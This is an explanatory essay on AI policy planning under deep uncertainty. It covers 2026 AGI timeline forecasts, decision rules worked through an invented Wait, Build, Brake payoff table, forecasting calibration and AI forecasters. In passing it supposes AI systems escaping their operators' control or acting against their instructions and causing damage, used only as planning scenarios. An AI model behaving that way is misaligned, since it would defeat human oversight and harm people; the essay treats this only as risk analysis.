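# Planning for AI under deep uncertainty: forecasts, worst cases, scenarios and adaptive plans

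## The planning problem and a worked decision

Planning for artificial intelligence (AI) under deep uncertainty means choosing laws, budgets, safety measures and research programmes for AI when the people responsible cannot agree on how fast the technology will advance or what it will do. Governments, AI companies, their investors and the foundations that fund safety research all face this task. Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Some well-informed people expect AGI, or something close to it, in 2027, while others with good forecasting records expect it around the middle of the century. A regulator or a testing laboratory can take years to set up, so many of the choices must be made before anyone knows which group is right.

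### Who has to decide, and on what evidence

A government has to decide whether to require outside audits of the most capable AI systems, how many testers of its own to hire, and whether to restrict development at all. An AI company has to decide how much to spend on protecting its models from theft and when to hold back a finished model. A research funder has to choose projects that may take five years to produce results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report drafted largely by language models and directed and checked by researchers at the policy institute RAND. It treats a forecast as one input to a decision, alongside the decision-maker's aims, feasible actions, legal and financial limits, and tolerance for risk. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may therefore reach opposite conclusions,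 because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Evidence can be thin when planners need it. In autumn 2026 four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. On November 5 METR reported that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders mostly cannot judge how convincing the data are. One sceptic complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence. Rules for independent audits are still being worked out in state laws, agreements with the White House and Congress,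 so for now companies decide who may examine their systems and data.

Other data point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal OpenAI and Google figures on the length of real research tasks that AI systems complete. He finds that these tasks are far shorter than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed figures. So the alarmed and the sceptical are relying partly on data from different companies, and an official who read both in November 2026 had no way to reconcile them.

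Waiting for the dispute to end is also a decision, and it has drawbacks. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets two tests for any plan made in the meantime. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, since superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might arrive that year. It is also bad if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer. Mowshowitz thinks it somewhat less likely than not that AI able to fully automate AI research will appear in 2027, but he applies both tests anyway. Passing both is hard because emergency measures that a country could bear for a year may be ruinous over fifteen, while institutions that would work well over that longer period may take more than a year to set up.

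### Forecasts, hopes and contingency plans

People often apply the proverb "hope for the best, plan for the worst" to decisions like this. Its advice is easier to understand if we distinguish forecasts, hopes and contingency plans. A forecast says what is likely, a hope says what somebody wants, and a contingency plan sets out what somebody will do if a particular thing happens, whether or not they expect it. A family that buys fire insurance has a contingency plan for a fire, hopes never to use it, and may well forecast, correctly, that it never will.

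The proverb combines a hope with a contingency plan but includes no forecast. This hardly matters when preparation takes few resources. A ministry can draft an emergency procedure for an AI system that escapes its operators' control without first asking how likely such an escape is. When preparation requires a lot of money or staff, or means giving up benefits, a planner needs at least a rough idea of whether the worst has one chance in three or one in ten thousand, but the proverb's advice is the same either way. It also doesn't specify which bad outcome counts as the worst. For AI, the candidates range from mass unemployment to human extinction, and measures against one may do little about another.

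There is still a respectable case for planning without agreed odds. Sarma and colleagues draw it from national defence, where planners disagree about how likely a given crisis is but prepare for it anyway. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. A conflict over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 calls for thorough planning even if its likelihood is low, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the rapid arrival of AGI in the same way. This is a good argument for having a plan ready, but it is weaker as guidance on how much to spend, since defence ministries do not fund every contingency equally, presumably in part because some are more likely than others.

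A single statement can also be both a forecast and an exhortation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) explains that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) adds that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His estimate may be sincere, but a planner who wants to use such a number in a calculation has to ask whether the speaker meant it as an estimate or as a way to prompt action.

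### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, and most later work starts from that distinction. Under risk, the odds are known, either by calculation, as with a roulette wheel, or from long records, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. Some questions about AI are matters of risk. For example, a company that has handled ten million customer requests can state how often its system fails on such requests. The arrival of AGI has no comparable record, because it would happen only once and has not clearly happened yet.

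Deep uncertainty is a wider notion that covers situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) says the uncertainty can concern the probabilities of the main contingencies, the actions available now and later, the outcomes of those actions, and the value of those outcomes. All four kinds arise in AI policy. A government does not know how likely very fast progress is, whether it will still be able to order a pause in 2029, or whether outside audits would catch a dangerous system. Its ministers may also disagree on how many years of faster medical research would justify a given increase in the risk of catastrophe.

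The phrase "or cannot agree on" makes that definition broader than Knight's uncertainty, which is a lack of usable odds. Deep uncertainty can also exist when everybody has precise odds but the odds conflict. For example, one group of forecasters might give a cabinet a detailed probability distribution centred on 2027 while another gives it one centred on 2050, and the cabinet has no accepted reason to prefer either.

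According to orthodox decision theory, a rational planner can always form their own probabilities, weighing the two groups as seems best, and then act as though the odds were known. Helgeson describes research on deep uncertainty as starting from the suspicion that in some settings the gaps are too severe for this to be good advice. The dispute is partly about human psychology and partly about mathematics. The mathematics is easier to see in an example, which comes after a look at how far apart the forecasts are.

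### The spread of AGI forecasts in 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a standing panel of AI experts together with superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert puts the date at 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Newspaper summaries tend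 to omit this condition, but it lowers the overall probability. Someone who accepted both expert medians would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave this an even chance by 2042. They gave an even chance that all occupations could be automated by 2098. The 56-year gap is strange, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though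 differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. A planner who cites only 2042 is therefore choosing one of two answers that seem to conflict.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought this would likely arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They relied heavily on METR's report from five days earlier. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

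So the central dates run from 2027 to 2050, or to 2098 if the question is about occupations. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. An AI that replaces AI researchers might not be able to do a tax lawyer's work, and it might exist inside one company for a long time before anybody could buy it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test.

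But researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether and when it will arrive. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers one definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI existed already, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, so no single percentage deserves much weight. The spread of answers does fit Sarma and colleagues' finding that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different views.

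Forecasters also change their minds quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that most forecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months, which counts somewhat in favour of the earlier dates. A five-year programme tied to any one of these dates may be outdated before it has hired its staff.

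Planners need estimates of the danger as well as dates, since fast progress might turn out well. These estimates vary just as widely. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10%, and an average of about 18%, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About half gave 10% or more, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. These figures are judgements about something without precedent.

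### An invented example with three plans and three futures

The numbers in this example are made up and serve only to show how different decision rules apply to the same facts.

A government must adopt one of three plans this year. Under Wait, it keeps its present rules and spends nothing extra until the evidence is clearer. Under Build capacity (Build), it pays now for testers, secure facilities, emergency powers and trained staff, without restricting AI. Under Brake, it restricts the development and use of advanced AI at once. The government considers three futures. In the slow future, AI improves gradually and does little harm. In the steady future, AI improves at a strong but manageable pace. In the third, progress is fast and dangerous. The table gives the result of each plan in each future in points, counting all benefits, harms and spending. Higher numbers are better.

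| Plan | Slow future | Steady future | Fast, dangerous future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Brake | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Wait does best if AI turns out slow, because the government has spent nothing and given up nothing. It ends in disaster if AI is fast and dangerous. Build loses 15 points in the slow future, where the government has paid for testers and facilities it hardly needs, and it reduces the harm in the fast future but doesn't eliminate it. Brake gives up much of the benefit of AI in the slow and steady futures. It comes out ahead only in the fast future, where AI still brings some large benefits despite the restrictions.

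Decision theorists call such a grid a state-consequence matrix, and building one takes a good deal of judgement before any decision rule is applied. Helgeson stresses that someone must first identify the plans worth considering, divide the possible futures into sensible groups and work out what each plan would lead to in every group. If the best plan is missing from the table, no rule can select it. The fast future in the example also groups a large cyberattack with the loss of human control, although Build might score 70 in one case and 10 in the other.

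Standard decision theory also assumes that the choice of plan does not change the probabilities of the futures, which is harder to defend in AI policy than in most fields. A city that enlarges its reservoir does not change the rainfall, but a large country that tries to slow AI development might well change how fast AI develops. A column headed "fast" would then mean different things in different rows. One remedy is to define the futures by what the technology would allow if nobody held it back. The AI Futures Project adopted this convention in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after finding that its members had not been clear among themselves whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Its forecasts now describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. In the example below, the probabilities likewise describe what the technology would allow, and the points already include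 any effect a plan has on the pace.

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. Before applying any decision rule, the government could reject a dominated plan without considering probabilities. Here no plan is dominated, because each of the three is the best in exactly one future.

### Choosing with probabilities

The expected value of a plan is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the slow, steady and fast futures have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which add up to 1, and a plan's results in them are r₁, r₂ and r₃, then

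expected value = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + p₃ × r₃

and the rule is to take the plan with the highest figure. Suppose the government's advisers settle on 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Wait then scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 78. Build scores 77.5 and Brake 51, so the rule picks Wait, by half a point. Now suppose that a worrying report moves a tenth of the probability from the slow future to the fast one, giving 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Wait drops to 68, Build to 73, and Brake edges up to 52. Build now leads by five points.

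At first sight this is bad news for anyone who distrusts AI forecasts, since a shift of ten percentage points, far less than the disagreement among real forecasters, has overturned the decision. A closer look is more comforting. Hold the steady future at 0.3 and call the probability of the fast future p, so that the slow future has 0.7 − p. The three expected values become:

- Wait: 88 − 100p
- Build: 82 − 45p
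- Brake: 50 + 10p

Build beats Wait when 55p exceeds 6, which happens at a p of about 0.11. Brake beats Build when 55p exceeds 32, at about 0.58. Build is therefore the best plan when p is between about 11% and 58%. An adviser who gives the fast future a 15% chance and one who gives it a 50% chance should both vote for Build, so they can act without agreeing on the probability. An adviser who gives it a 5% chance would vote for Wait, so the probability is worth arguing about with that adviser.

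A rough forecast is therefore enough if the whole range of opinion lies on one side of the point where the best plan changes. How wide that range can be depends on the scores in the table. If the facilities and staff under Build cost more, so that it scored 75 in the slow future instead of 85, Build would lead only when the chance of a fast future was between 20% and about 56%. The probability of the steady future also matters. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.3, Build (at its original 85) beats Wait only when the chance of a fast future is above about 22%. If it is 0.5, Build beats Wait whenever there is any chance of a fast future.

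Expected value does not reflect how widely a plan's results vary around their average. In the first calculation, Wait has the highest expected value, 78, despite a one-in-ten chance of scoring zero, while Build averages half a point less but never scores below 40. Many people would give up half a point for that protection. A decision theorist would answer that the points should be utilities, which already reflect how much the planner dislikes a disaster, and that a planner who feels this way should have scored the disaster below zero. This is sound in theory, but it requires a cabinet to state how many times worse a catastrophe is than a wasted budget, which few cabinets could do credibly. The calculation also treats a probability of one in ten the same way whether it comes from a century of records or from a guess.

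### Choosing without probabilities

Other rules need only the table. Maximin, the most cautious of them, looks up the worst result of each plan and takes the plan whose worst result is best:

choose the plan with the highest value of min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

The worst results are 0 for Wait, 40 for Build and 50 for Brake, so maximin picks Brake. It would pick Brake even if the fast future had one chance in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. It also compares only the worst results, so raising Build's result in the slow future from 85 to 1,000 would not change the choice. Maximin is the obvious way to turn "plan for the worst" into a formula, but not the only one. A person who follows the proverb may mean only that something should be ready if the worst happens, and Build meets that description as well as Brake does.

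Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, starts from the thought that a plan deserves blame only for what another plan would have done better. A plan's regret in a given future is the best result that any plan achieves in that future, minus the plan's own result. The rule finds each plan's largest regret and takes the plan for which that figure is smallest:

choose the plan with the lowest value of max(b₁ − r₁, b₂ − r₂, b₃ − r₃)

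where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the best results in each column: 100, 75 and 60.

| Plan | Regret, slow | Regret, steady | Regret, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Build capacity | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Brake | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret picks Build. Brake, which maximin favoured, does badly here because the government would lose 50 points if AI progress turned out to be slow, and minimax regret counts a lost benefit the same as a harm. That equal weighting may be wrong for AI, because a country can usually make up lost growth later but perhaps cannot recover from losing control of its AI systems.

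Like maximin, the rule ignores probabilities. More oddly, its ranking of two plans can depend on a third plan that nobody will choose. Suppose the table also includes a total shutdown of AI, worth 0 in the slow and steady futures and 100 in the fast one. The best result in the fast column is now 100, so Build's regret there rises from 20 to 60 and Brake's from 0 to 40. The largest regrets become 100 for Wait, 60 for Build, 50 for Brake and 100 for the shutdown. The rule now picks Brake instead of Build, although neither plan has changed and the shutdown ties with Wait for last place. This matters in politics, where people propose extreme options partly to make others look moderate.

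The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a rule for people who find maximin too gloomy. The planner chooses a weight a between 0 and 1, the degree of optimism, and scores each plan by mixing its best and worst results:

score = a × best result + (1 − a) × worst result

In the example, Wait scores 100a, Build scores 40 + 45a and Brake scores 50 + 10a. When a is 0, the rule is the same as maximin. When a is 1, the rule ranks plans only by their best results and Wait comes first. Brake scores highest when a is below about 0.29, Build when a is between about 0.29 and 0.73, and Wait when a is higher. At a = 0.5, halfway between pessimism and optimism, Build scores 62.5, Brake 55 and Wait 50.

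This score depends only on a plan's best and worst results. Build's 75 in the steady future could fall to 41 without changing its Hurwicz score, even if the steady future were by far the most probable. The rule also applies the optimism weight to each plan's best result separately, whichever future that result is in, so an optimism of 0.8 is not a forecast that good futures have an 80% chance, though it is easy to mistake for one. Wait and Build do best in the slow future, while Brake does best in the fast, dangerous one. The weight therefore favors slow progress when scoring the first two plans and fast, dangerous progress when scoring Brake, which no single set of beliefs about AI would justify.

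## Acting on calibrated probabilities

Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all let a government choose a plan without saying how likely each future is. Many forecasting researchers think a government that does so gives up information it could have had. They want planners to assign a probability to each future, track how accurate their probabilities are, and choose the plan with the highest expected value. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have done much to build the evidence for this view, and the Forecasting Research Institute applies their methods to AI. The view is also popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

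### Why state a number

The case for using numerical probabilities starts from the vagueness of ordinary language. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on the context. If a minister says that AI might cause a catastrophe this decade, no outcome can prove the minister wrong. The paper also describes how experts excuse a failed prediction by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Anyone who predicts AGI without a date can use both excuses. A probability with a date attached makes them harder to use, and a few hundred such probabilities give a track record. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible* quotes an article that Tetlock co-wrote on how forecasters benefit: "Explicit quantification enables explicit accuracy feedback,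 which enables learning."

Numerical probabilities also help planners decide how much to spend, which the proverb about planning for the worst leaves open. Suppose a disaster would do 100 points of damage to a country, and some measure would certainly prevent it. The measure is worth up to 20 points if the disaster has a one in five chance of happening, but only up to a tenth of a point if the chance is one in a thousand.

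In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match the usual verbal categories, and the forecasts became less accurate. This result counts against the common objection that figures such as 15% or 35% are false precision, and that "unlikely" is as much as anybody can honestly say about world affairs.

### Calibration and the Brier score

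A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, since a single event either happens or doesn't. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In the version that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used, the score for a yes-or-no question is

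Brier score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Saying 50% always scores 0.5.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.50, and if she claims certainty, it worsens to 0.60.

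Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.42. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest, and finds that it rains at those rates, is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.18. Statisticians call the difference resolution, the ability to tell the occasions when something will happen from those when it won't. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* makes a similar comparison for the tournament described below. A forecaster who was always 80% confident and right 80% of the time would score 0.32, about the middle of the field, while one who was 93% confident and right 93% of the time would score about 0.13, close to the very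 best.

Calibrated forecasts need resolution to change decisions. In the invented example, the government gave the fast, dangerous future a 10% chance and the steady future 30%, and chose Wait with an expected value of 78 points. An adviser who can only repeat "10%" adds nothing to that value, however well calibrated he is. Suppose another adviser, also calibrated, will study the evidence and report either 2% (a four-in-five chance) or 42% (a one-in-five chance). Her figures average 10%, the same as his. But after hearing 2% the government would keep Wait, with an expected value of 86, and after hearing 42% it would switch to Build, with an expected value of 63.1 instead of the 46 it would get from Wait. Before she reports, the expected value is about 81.4, so her advice adds about 3.4 points.

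### What the Good Judgment Project found

Most of the evidence that people can learn to do this comes from a tournament begun in 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method beat the rival groups by 40% and the simple average of a control group, made up of untrained people working alone, by 60%.

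The project also included experiments. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 2,246 people with at least a bachelor's degree to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, others received training in imagining scenarios, and the rest received none. Some worked alone, some saw what others had forecast, some worked in teams, and some traded in a prediction market. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more, and teams did better than individuals. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied the training over four years and found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

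After the first year, the project put the best 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. They continued to forecast well, though sceptics had attributed their first-year results to luck. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
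| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Team with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. It is hard to say how much of this was talent, because they also made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for ordinary teams, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that the flattering label may have motivated them. The distinction between talent and effort may not matter much to a ministry that wants better forecasts, since it can both select forecasters in the same way and encourage the same effort.

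A single result proves little about a forecasting method. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question as a yes. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the untrained individuals' 1.31, even though their method was sound. This is why forecasters want to be judged on hundreds of questions. The arrival of AGI is a single question, so a sound method could do badly on it too.

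The results are also limited to short-term forecasts, since the project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. A later study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) reports that even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to distinguish from random guessers at three to five years. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a trained team could tell a government what AI companies will probably do by next summer, but not that anybody can choose well between 2027 and 2050 as the date of AGI.

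### From a vague worry to a probability

To improve on its guess of 10% for the fast, dangerous future, the invented government first needs a question that somebody could settle. Scoblic and Tetlock use what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. "Will AI progress be fast and dangerous?" fails for the same reason. The government might ask instead whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will have caused at least $10 billion of damage. This narrower question may miss some of what ministers fear, so they will probably need several.

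The next step is to find the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The forecasters of the China Sea question started from a base rate of 20%. This step is weakest for AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Convergence Analysis observes that many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear class of similar events, because humanity has never been through a transition of this kind. A forecaster can still use loose comparisons, such as how often a technical trend has continued for another four years, but two sensible people may choose different comparisons and start from very different probabilities.

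Breaking the question into parts makes such disagreements easier to find. The government's forecasters might estimate a 50% chance that AI can automate most AI research by 2030, a 50% chance that progress then speeds up sharply, and a 40% chance that safeguards fail if it does. Multiplying these gives 10%. An adviser whose answer is 30% can now say which of the three estimates she disputes. Breaking the question down also guards against a common error. People tend to think a war with China over Taiwan is more likely than a war with China from any cause, because the more detailed story sounds more plausible. But the breakdown can miss other routes to disaster. If AI could also cause great harm without automating research, 10% is too low.

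Forecasters also have to update their probabilities as news arrives. In the earlier example, a worrying report moved the fast future from 10% to 20%. In odds, that is a move from 1:9 to 1:4, which is justified if such a report is 2.25 times as likely to appear when the fast future is on its way as when it isn't. The adviser therefore has to estimate how often alarming reports appear when nothing much follows. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters both overreact and underreact to news, and that underreaction was the bigger problem. Failing to update especially harmed the accuracy of people who claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made early in the life of a question were right only about 70% of the time.

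Last, somebody has to combine the forecasts. A plain average does well. In the example, three advisers who put the fast future at 5%, 15% and 50% average about 23%, which is well inside the range where Build is best. The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages away from 50%, which improved accuracy by 35% over unweighted averaging. Collins explains why in *Better forecasting*. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, somebody who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. One simple formula replaces the average p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. But if everyone has read the same reports, they have no separate information to combine, and the adjustment only adds overconfidence. This is a danger with AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the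 same mistakes.

### Forecasts that depend on the policy

All this work may still produce a number that a planner can't use. Sarma and colleagues think officials have neglected forecasts partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome with and without a particular government policy.

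Suppose forecasters put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 20%, and the chance that the government will hire a large team of testers at 50%. The same 20% could be an average of 21% without the testers and 19% with them, or of 32% without and 8% with. If the attack would do 100 points of damage and the testers cost 10 points, hiring them isn't worth it in the first case, where they prevent 2 points of expected damage, but is in the second, where they prevent 24.

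Some well-known AI forecasts are already conditional, but on only one policy. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A government considering Brake also needs a forecast of the dates if somebody does.

Conditional forecasts are hard to interpret and hard to score. Governments often act because they are alarmed, so a forecaster may believe that an attack is more likely if ministers hire testers, even though the testers help. To avoid this, the question has to specify that the government hires them next month for reasons unrelated to any new danger. Scoring is hard because the government will either hire the testers or not, and nobody learns whether the forecast for the other case was right. IARPA's tournament included some conditional questions, but it scored forecasters only on the condition that came true.

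### Short questions for long futures

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to work around the three-to-five-year limit. They argued that scenarios give too broad a view to act on and that forecasts are too narrow. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill two Americans by December, but an official wants to know how much China will threaten American interests over decades. They suggested writing a few long-range scenarios and attaching to each a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would suggest whether that future is emerging.

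Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050 from a RAND study: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. The cluster of questions for a triumphant China includes whether China would control Itu Aba, an island Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, whether its growth would exceed 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If forecasters raised their estimate for the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once, but national strategy should not change because of that one forecast. It might be time to change it if the forecasts for the whole cluster shifted together toward that scenario.

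Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that clusters of questions improve on these lists because the questions are precise, because a varied set keeps analysts from fixing on one sign, and because the forecast can change before the event occurs. To illustrate the last advantage, suppose the invented government asks whether, by the end of next year, an AI company will credibly report that AI does most of its research. The forecasters think a yes has a 5% chance in the slow future, 30% in the steady one and 80% in the fast one. With starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overall chance of a yes is 20%. A yes would raise the probability of the fast future from 10% to 40%, and a no would lower it to 2.5%. If the forecast of a yes climbs from 20% to 60% and nothing else has changed, the probability of the fast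 future becomes 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 25%. The government should then move from Wait to Build without waiting for the answer.

The sum depends on the 5%, 30% and 80%, which are judgements about how a short-range event relates to a long-range future. Nobody can score them until the future arrives. A question is also useless if its answer would probably be the same in every scenario, which may be true of the question about Chinese growth above 10%. Scoblic and Tetlock give reasons to expect clusters to work, but they don't cite a trial in which clusters did work.

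### AI systems as forecasters

Several scenarios, ten questions for each, two versions of every question for each policy, and weekly updates would exhaust a team of superforecasters. In 2026 AI systems became good enough to do much of this work. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In September such a system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting site, and others came second and fifth.

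The fairest comparison is probably another Metaculus series, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The choice of bots still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bot entrants lost by about 12 points. Four of the professionals individually outscored every bot.

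ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion, but its results are more contested. According to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, the test's questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases, and nobody knows the answers when the models reply. In July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer models are being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that on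 the market questions no entrant, human or machine, had clearly beaten the market price that ForecastBench supplied with the question.

That finding matters to planners because few markets exist on what an AI law would achieve, and a system that does well when it starts from a good market price may do worse without one. Developers can also test their systems on past questions, whereas people may remember the outcomes. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions claims that such tests show parity with human forecasters, because information about the outcomes often leaks in. AI forecasters can now give a government answers to hundreds of short-range questions, with reasons attached and daily updates. This makes question clusters practical, though nobody has shown that AI systems can forecast further ahead than people do.

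### The probabilities inside every plan

Defenders of this approach argue that planners who find these numbers too shaky to use still rely on probabilities, even if they don't state them. As Scoblic and Tetlock write, "Every policy is a prediction." The political scientist Gleditsch similarly argues in *One without the Other?* that anyone who prescribes a policy is making a claim about its future consequences and should treat that claim as a prediction.

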